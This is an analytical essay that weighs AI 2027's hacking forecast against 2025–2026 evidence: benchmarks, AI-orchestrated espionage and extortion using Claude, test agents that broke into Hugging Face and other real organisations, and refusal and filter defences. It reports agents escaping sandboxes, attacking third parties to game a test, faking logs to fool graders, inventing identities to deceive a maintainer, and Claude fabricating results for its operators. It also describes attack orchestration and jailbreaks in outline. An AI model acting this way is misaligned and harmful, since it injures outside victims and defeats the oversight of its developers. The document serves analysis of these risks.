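CyScenarioBench, one of the harder tests, comes from the security company Irregular. It counts only complete attacks and allows one attempt. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 0%. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in 2026, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%. As with AISI's network, a leading model from the end of 2025 completed no attacks, and newer models completed some within months.

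Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI is less sure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws across 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 average, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers.

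Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) listed a top score of 80.36%, from a model called Wonder, on 5 November 2026. CyberBench tests finding and patching flaws and is unrelated to Cybench despite the similar name, so this score isn't evidence about Dean's forecast.

### OpenAI's hacking ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for hacking as well as for biology. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

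In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was below the High level in hacking. OpenAI gave it 12 attempts at each of more than 100 puzzles, and it did about as well as o3. OpenAI also tested whether it could attack a simulated online shop with a small network. ChatGPT agent and the older models could not complete the attack unaided or with a rough plan, and succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

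OpenAI gave its first High rating in hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes the rating as a precaution, like the company's first High rating in biology. The date fits Agent-1's public release in AI 2027 well. High is a more demanding standard than being a good hacker, but a precautionary rating doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex met that standard.

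The next level, Critical, followed about seven months later. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached it. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level. The closest match in AI 2027 is Agent-2, which doesn't appear until early 2027.

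## The espionage campaign run largely through Claude in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write programs and run commands on a computer. Over the next ten days, it found that a group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to the Chinese state and labelled the group GTG-1002. It published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November as a full report and a shorter summary.

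GTG-1002 attacked real organisations, so the case bears more directly on AI 2027's hacking warning than scores on puzzles and simulated networks do. It suggests that Claude could quickly do most of the work of a hacking campaign while people chose the targets and made the important decisions. It is weaker evidence that Claude was a highly skilled hacker. Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

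### What Claude did and what people did

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, some of them at major technology companies and government agencies. It banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

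The operators had built a program that gave tasks to several copies of Claude at once and tracked the results. They got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the computer systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
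| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting information | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Approved what to take |
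| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Used the records to resume work or pass it to colleagues |

In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

In its summary, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. If each of the 30 targets counts as one campaign, people would have had to step in at most about 180 times, and fewer in practice because most of the intrusions failed. A small team could manage that, which helps explain how the group could attack so many organisations at once.

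### What "80 to 90%" counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Tactical work means the individual steps of a break-in, such as examining a system or sorting stolen files. People made the strategic decisions, such as whom to attack. In the summary, Anthropic omits this distinction and credits AI with 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which sounds broader.

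Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't state what unit it counted. Claude's share of the requests must have been close to 100%, because it made thousands while the operators made only a few decisions, but its share of the critical decisions was close to zero.

Measured by working time, the operator's share in Anthropic's two examples is about 3 to 5%, if the shorter times are paired with each other and the longer times with each other. That is well below the 10 to 20% estimate, which presumably includes human work that the examples leave out, such as setting up each campaign.

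Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. It would not have seen any hours the operators spent building their framework or working by hand with other tools. This probably makes Claude's share of the work look larger than it was.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it wouldn't be remarkable by itself, because hackers have for decades used ordinary network scanners that run nearly all the individual checks automatically. Software that interprets the results and chooses the next step is more unusual, and Anthropic says Claude did both.

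Anthropic originally reported in its summary that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second, overstating the speed by a factor of roughly a thousand. On 14 November, the day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing commands, so Anthropic can infer that Claude was running the steps and not just advising a person who ran them, though the speed isn't evidence that Claude was skilled.

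### Invented and overstated results

Claude misled its operators too. Anthropic writes in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For example, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. In the summary, Anthropic mentions only occasional errors, and it gives no error rate in either document.

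According to Anthropic, the operators had to check all of Claude's claimed results carefully. This is hard to reconcile with examples in which they spent only a few minutes on hours of Claude's work. They may have checked less than they should have, or checking may be part of the human effort that the examples leave out.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, University of Melbourne, 2025) suggests that these errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. It is hard to judge whether that is a poor result, because spies don't publish their success rates and Anthropic's bans may have interrupted some attempts.

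Anthropic considers the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. The errors also limit what can be concluded from the case, because the group's results came from Claude together with people who could recognise a false report.

### The extortion case of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher.

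Claude helped at every stage. It searched for vulnerable systems, assisted during live break-ins and organised the stolen records. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim.

In November, Anthropic called GTG-1002 an escalation from the extortion case because people there had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". The details partly support this contrast. The criminal in the extortion case worked alongside Claude during the break-ins, while GTG-1002's framework moved from task to task and returned to a person only for approval.

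But in August Anthropic had described the extortion case differently, saying that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in remarks reproduced in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. A person probably did direct more of the work in the extortion case than in the espionage campaign. Still, the change in Anthropic's description is a reason to treat its statements about autonomy as rough impressions rather than measurements.

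The extortion case is also more informative about what Claude can add. A state-sponsored group presumably had trained hackers already, so Claude mainly saved them time. The extortionist seems to have been one person doing work that would normally take a team. The extortionist also reached more victims than GTG-1002 did, but the comparison is unfair because the spies had picked their targets in advance, while the extortionist could attack any target that a search showed to be vulnerable.

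### Did the campaign happen as Anthropic described it?

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some security researchers called the account "made up" or accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

Most of the complaints were about missing evidence. Security companies normally publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces that other organisations can look for on their own networks, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Anthropic published no indicators, and it didn't name the victims or the tools. As Murray points out, this left defenders unable to tell whether the same campaign had hit them.

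The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* compares Anthropic's report unfavorably with one that the security company Volexity published in October. Volexity described a China-linked group that it believed was using language models, and it included indicators of compromise. The article also quotes a security specialist who complained that little of Anthropic's information was verifiable.

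The same article reports a more hostile charge from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would drive open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models. The incident is also an odd argument against open models, since the attackers used a closed one. But it is reasonable to worry that an AI company can benefit from a story in which its product does the work of a team of experts, even when the story is about crime.

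Anthropic said in its report that it had privately informed the affected organisations and the authorities, so some people outside the company could check at least part of its account. It also argued that the abilities the attackers exploited are crucial for defence, and said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case. That explains why Anthropic keeps developing such models, but it doesn't make the account easier to verify.

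SC Media noted at the time that confirmation can be slow, because victims may want to finish their own investigations first and governments coordinate before publicly blaming anyone. The research organisation MITRE has since added the case to its catalogue of attacks, but its entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it isn't independent confirmation.

MITRE is also more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible. It refers to an espionage group with a "likely China nexus". Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but published no evidence for this. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

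The campaign probably happened. Anthropic admitted that spies had used its product despite its safeguards, that the model had made things up and that most of the intrusions had failed. A company inventing a story to advertise itself would have had little reason to include these details. Inventing one would also have been risky, because the authorities and organisations that Anthropic said it had notified could have contradicted it. The attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure deserve less confidence, since outsiders can't check either.

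### Was it new?

Other critics accepted that the campaign had taken place but doubted that it was very new. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals already use to test networks, and defenders know how to deal with those. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Other researchers had found that AI agents couldn't complete long tasks without human input and didn't automate attacks much better than older hacking tools.

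The case didn't surprise Murray, because hacking is so similar to programming and Claude Code was already popular for that. But the suggestion that the attackers had got Claude to work more reliably than usual made him wary.

Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the group's framework was important because it joined these tools together, and that the lack of custom software meant such attacks could spread quickly. Other people would need only the same free tools, a capable model and a program to connect them. Because this prediction is about attackers in general, later cases test it better than GTG-1002 does.

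AI-assisted hacking was not new by November 2025. OpenAI had reported in October that attackers were using its models for tasks such as building basic malware prototypes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published eight days before Anthropic's report, described malware in active use that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Anthropic made the narrower claim that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention. That may well be true, but it depends on how one reads "largely".

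### How good a hacker was Claude?

The GTG-1002 case fits AI 2027's explanation of hacking skill as a by-product of training in coding. The attackers used a commercial programming tool, and Anthropic lists coding first among the skills useful for cyberattacks.

Claude's performance also resembles AI 2027's description of Agent-1, its fictional model in early 2026. The AI Futures Project wrote that Agent-1 would be bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, but that a day's work can usually be split into shorter pieces, so one could think of it as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". In the espionage campaign, Claude worked for a few hours at a time, sometimes made false reports, and then waited for a manager's approval.

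Claude's level of skill is harder to judge. It found weaknesses in real systems and wrote its own code to exploit them, which is more than running someone else's tools. But Anthropic says the operation relied little on advanced methods of attack. A competent professional with plenty of time could probably have done most of the same things, and Claude's advantage was that many copies could work quickly at the same time. This is consistent with the fact that the late-2025 models failed to complete AISI's simulated network attack.

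So the campaign supports the warning if "a good hacker" means a useful member of a team supervised by humans, but not if it means a model that hacks well by itself.

GTG-1002 was using a public version of Claude by September 2025, slightly ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, where the public gets Agent-1 in early 2026. Anthropic doesn't say which version it was, but it can't have been Opus 4.5, the model that met AI 2027's Cybench forecast, because that came out in November.

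AI 2027 warned only of an ability to hack, and its chapters for 2025 contain no such campaign. When Chinese intelligence agencies appear in mid-2026, they are planning to steal OpenBrain's model with the help of human spies. The real group apparently did not need to steal Claude to use it against other organisations. It would be unfair to count the omission as a failed prediction, since a short scenario leaves out most of a year's events. But readers would have been wrong to infer from the absence of attacks in the early chapters that misuse would not begin until 2027.

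### From one group to many

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

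| Anthropic's label | Who was behind it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals thought to belong to the ShinyHunters network | Data from about 200 organisations through one breached software provider |
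| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal group or individual | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 of them entered |

The most striking case is the activist who, working alone, got into a third of the political parties, media organisations and other bodies on a list of 42, then built a search engine for searching stolen data for people connected with a political movement. State-backed GTG-1002 had succeeded in only a handful of about 30 attempted intrusions, though its targets were probably better defended.

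Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases don't quite support this. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. The activist had a tool for finding and testing exposed access keys. The cases make it very plausible that one moderately skilled person can now do the work of several, but they don't measure uplift because none includes a comparison group.

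Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't represent typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to make tools for attacks, the most common use. Even this sample includes only people Anthropic caught, who may have been less careful than those it didn't catch.

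The 2026 report partly addresses the complaint about missing evidence, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the new cases. It also attributes the 2025 campaign more cautiously than before, to a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

People still made the decisions that mattered most to them: which targets to choose, whether the results were good, and how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. For example, the Russian-speaking spies stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and a human made each targeting decision.

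### Signs of new skill in 2026

The 2025 espionage campaign showed speed and scale more than technical originality. In 2026, better evidence emerged that AI could help attackers discover previously unreported software flaws. A flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't yet know about it and so has had no time to fix it.

The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report used Claude to search for such flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory, but Anthropic doesn't say the group used them against a victim. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites.

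Google independently found a similar case, which it announced in May 2026 in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. It was the first zero-day attack code that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google discovered the flaw and told the software's maker, which fixed it. The criminals' own errors had probably hindered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

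These cases come closer to the stronger reading of "a good hacker", but they date from 2026 and involve new flaws of familiar kinds. Anthropic states that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique and that most began with old problems, such as stolen passwords and outdated software.

Human involvement declined further in the autumn. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). On an exposed server, Google's analysts had found a system that used several AI models to turn newly released security updates into attacks on sites that hadn't installed them. Notes on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education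 websites.

The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, is broader than Google's words support. Google was describing the stage of finding and using a flaw, and a person had still set up the system and apparently chosen what kind of site to attack. Even so, Google considered this a first, 14 months after GTG-1002, which supports the view that people had played a real part in the earlier campaign.

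The FBI was also worried about inexperienced attackers. On 13 November 2026, it issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI tool that attackers had used since at least August against financial, government, technology and other organisations. It warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Google's analysts found that, for now, tools of this kind work faster but less stealthily, leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

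The models also still report successes they haven't had. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared online but didn't work, and Help Net Security reports that security staff had to check each one. This may be less of a problem for attackers than it was for GTG-1002's operators in 2025, because a system that runs its own attack code can test whether the code works and no longer needs a person to catch that mistake.

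## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

When the AI Futures Project graded its hacking prediction in February 2026, it couldn't tell how well AI systems hacked without a person's help. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, and they attacked Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to, while looking for a way to cheat on the test.

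Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, and agents under test at the British institute AISI tried to attack real people and projects. These incidents show that the best models of mid-2026 can get into working companies' systems without a person directing them. They don't show whether the models of late 2025, the period that AI 2027's warning covered, could do the same. In the scenario, hacking without human direction becomes a worry only with Agent-2, in January 2027.

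### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to get a flag, a secret string like those in Cybench. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI writes that no model has solved 198 of the tasks. Many of these are probably impossible because the weakness doesn't really let anyone in, though nobody planned it that way. This mattered because an agent with a large budget that can't pass honestly will keep looking for another way. 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

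OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they could install software from a shared store. Agents found flaws in the store that its developer hadn't known about, and used it to reach the internet and post messages to each other. Agents had done much the same before.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes in the store, and some reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices. |
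| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of the store. An alert goes off, but staff advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. OpenAI discovers the break-in, replaces the store and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. |
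| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI gets an alert, connects its agents to the intrusion and discloses it. |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Those 700 were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never used the board. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

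The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and took assignments from a few coordinators. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's live systems to having administrator access across several groups of its servers. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

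In this case nobody picked the target or approved the break-in, whereas people had done both in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025. The target was also a working company whose security staff caught the intruders, while the simulated network on which the late-2025 models failed had no defenders. Still, the agents had very large computing budgets, hundreds of helpers and credentials that other people had carelessly exposed, all of which an ordinary attacker would lack.

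### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They hoped to use other people's test records on Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked.

They were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so an agent could have passed without the attack by submitting the flag.

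OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to steal solutions. METR's explanation seems more likely, because the agents already had the flags and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account, the agents did not want to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This lack of malice is only partly reassuring, since METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because the results might help the other agents, which they tended to treat as peers.

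### Safeguards and the discovery of the intrusion

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products, and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available with safeguards. As far as METR could tell, neither was a helpful-only version with its refusals trained away.

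The agents got through OpenAI's barrier mainly by finding new flaws, not because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI's worse mistake was to resume testing on 7 July, when the managers responsible for security incidents still didn't understand that agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response.

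Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company used its own AI tools to detect and analyse the intrusion, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It reported the attack to the police and then disclosed it publicly, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

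The alert at OpenAI two days later concerned agents attacking the company's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

This case is much easier to believe than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because the victim reported the intrusion before anyone had named a culprit. It began with another company's complaint to the police, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely, although some commentators suspected one when further incidents came to light that summer.

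METR's findings about motive are less certain than its counts. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed on seven questions with the company, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential material from their text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so AI agents did much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

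### Anthropic's three break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to results quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Three organisations were affected, one of them in four runs.

In this case, Claude reached real systems because of a misconfiguration. It was supposed to be solving hacking puzzles in a closed environment, and its instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the environment, which a third party had set up, was connected to the internet. Anthropic had left out its usual classifiers and monitoring, but the models still had their safety training. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it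 began the review, and notified the organisations on 27 July.

The six runs are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack that models will knowingly break rules, because a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target doesn't know it is attacking a real one. The runs may still be some evidence of this, because Paganini (2026) points out in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research prototype) didn't all react in the same way when signs appeared that the targets were real.

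The break-ins count fully as evidence of Claude's hacking ability, because its false belief didn't weaken anyone's defences. Some real targets are evidently no harder to break into than the puzzles. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### The British institute's 122 runs

In late July, AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do. The incident during these runs involved no misconfiguration.

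Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended the tests.

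None of these attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm, so the case adds little evidence of how skilled agents are. It does show how readily they will involve outsiders, which they did in about 8% of AISI's runs. Anthropic found one break-in for every 23,500 runs it reviewed, but the two rates aren't really comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts and had given its agents internet access.

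Another factor in AISI's technical report, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The lack of instructions does little to excuse inventing people to deceive a volunteer, though it would be a fair excuse for visiting the wrong website.

### Outside the hacking tests

There is some evidence that AI agents have tried to break into systems during ordinary work. A break-in of that kind would be more worrying than one during a hacking test, where the agent is supposed to hack something.

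In September, the New York Times reported at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's AI had hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays the report, says one agent had only been asked to retrieve data.

OpenAI's technical report contains better-documented examples from training. In May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to break out through the software store. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site that had no setting for it. It took administrator control of its machine and changed the time. The training then rewarded the agent for completing the task.

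OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. AI 2027 predicted that hacking skill would emerge as a by-product of training for other work. OpenAI's finding suggests that a tendency to use that skill can develop the same way, if the training rewards whatever gets the task done.

Further cases have followed since October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) describes, in Russian, an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing for administrators' passwords and private records on the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test in question.

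When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch, found the real server and went back to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. If the identification is right, the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Criminals, by contrast, want their agents to break in. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), an autonomous agent tried in December to steal cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity, which blocked it, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

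### How much the test conditions explain

The developers had removed filters, set impossible tasks, allowed agents to work for days or told them that nothing around them was real. OpenAI has evidence that such conditions matter. When it repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software used in its products, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it checked. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but bias probably doesn't explain all of such a large drop.

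The incidents are good evidence of what the models can do, which was the subject of AI 2027's warning, because Hugging Face had not weakened its defences to help OpenAI and a test environment can't give a model hacking skills it lacks. They don't reliably show how often an ordinary customer's agent will attack someone.

The conditions are also not so artificial from an attacker's point of view, because attackers try to remove safeguards too. In one campaign reported in November, the operator used a very long jailbreak, chose the targets and then mostly left an agent to attack a European telecoms company for more than two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the transcripts recorded no refusals.

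### Which of Agent-2's abilities have appeared

AI 2027's fictional safety team feared that Agent-2, if it escaped, could break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, all without human direction.

The break-ins happened about six months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Agents broke into Hugging Face and also into OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of a group of servers. That model was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking in September. The agents also worked together, as in the scenario, where Agent-2 is dangerous largely because thousands of copies can cooperate. METR thinks the agents on the message board achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

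There is only partial evidence of agents evading detection. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the record of some of their commands. All the fakes METR found were small trials, meant to fool an automatic grader the agents imagined rather than people. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the new message board's users, but more because its monitoring failed than because they hid well.

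The agents did not replicate themselves. They installed a small control program on Hugging Face's machines, but the models kept running on OpenAI's. Early on 12 July, a large number of agents suddenly stopped, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. The attack faded, and on 25 July OpenAI shut down the research model altogether. A model that had copied itself elsewhere would not have depended on OpenAI to keep running. To copy itself, it would have had to obtain its own weights, move them out unnoticed and find computers powerful enough to run them, which is a good deal more than stealing passwords and data.

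There is also little sign that the agents wanted to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. They did leave material in the shared store that outlasted them, including the keys that a different model picked up and used a week later.

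## Refusals, filters and the protection of model weights

In AI 2027, OpenBrain tells the government that Agent-1 is safe because the company has trained it to refuse malicious requests. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't trust refusals alone for biology, so they also put filters around their models, looked for users who had got past the filters, and banned them.

According to the companies' own tests, these measures made it much harder to get dangerous biological help from their best models. But they did much less to stop hackers, and they stop working once someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them.

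### Refusal training

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help in making a biological weapon. It also trained the model not to give detailed practical instructions for dual-use research, which can serve medicine as well as weapons. It then tested the model with hard prompts from people with relevant doctorates who had tried to get forbidden answers from it. The model responded safely to 87.9% of them, and the older o4-mini to 77.9%.

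Failing on one hard prompt in eight is a serious weakness, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had the same 12% chance of working, an attacker who tried five times would have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models. Many of these were universal jailbreaks, meaning that a single one works on most questions in a field.

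AI 2027 was therefore right to be sceptical of OpenBrain's assurance. Judging by the 2025 models, a company that relied only on training could honestly have promised that its model would refuse most people, but not that it would refuse a determined attacker.

### Filters on questions and answers

With Opus 4, Anthropic began running classifiers on both prompts and answers. It listed uses it wanted to forbid, clearly harmless uses, and acceptable uses that came close to forbidden ones. It then generated example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to distinguish between them.

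OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent has two stages. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether it is safe to show the user.

| Company | Test material | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| Anthropic | 25 harmful biology questions in about 10,000 disguised versions | 99.7% |
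| Anthropic | Successful jailbreaks of an early version of the classifiers | 98.3% |
| Anthropic | SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| OpenAI | Biology among ordinary conversations (fast classifier) | 96.0% |
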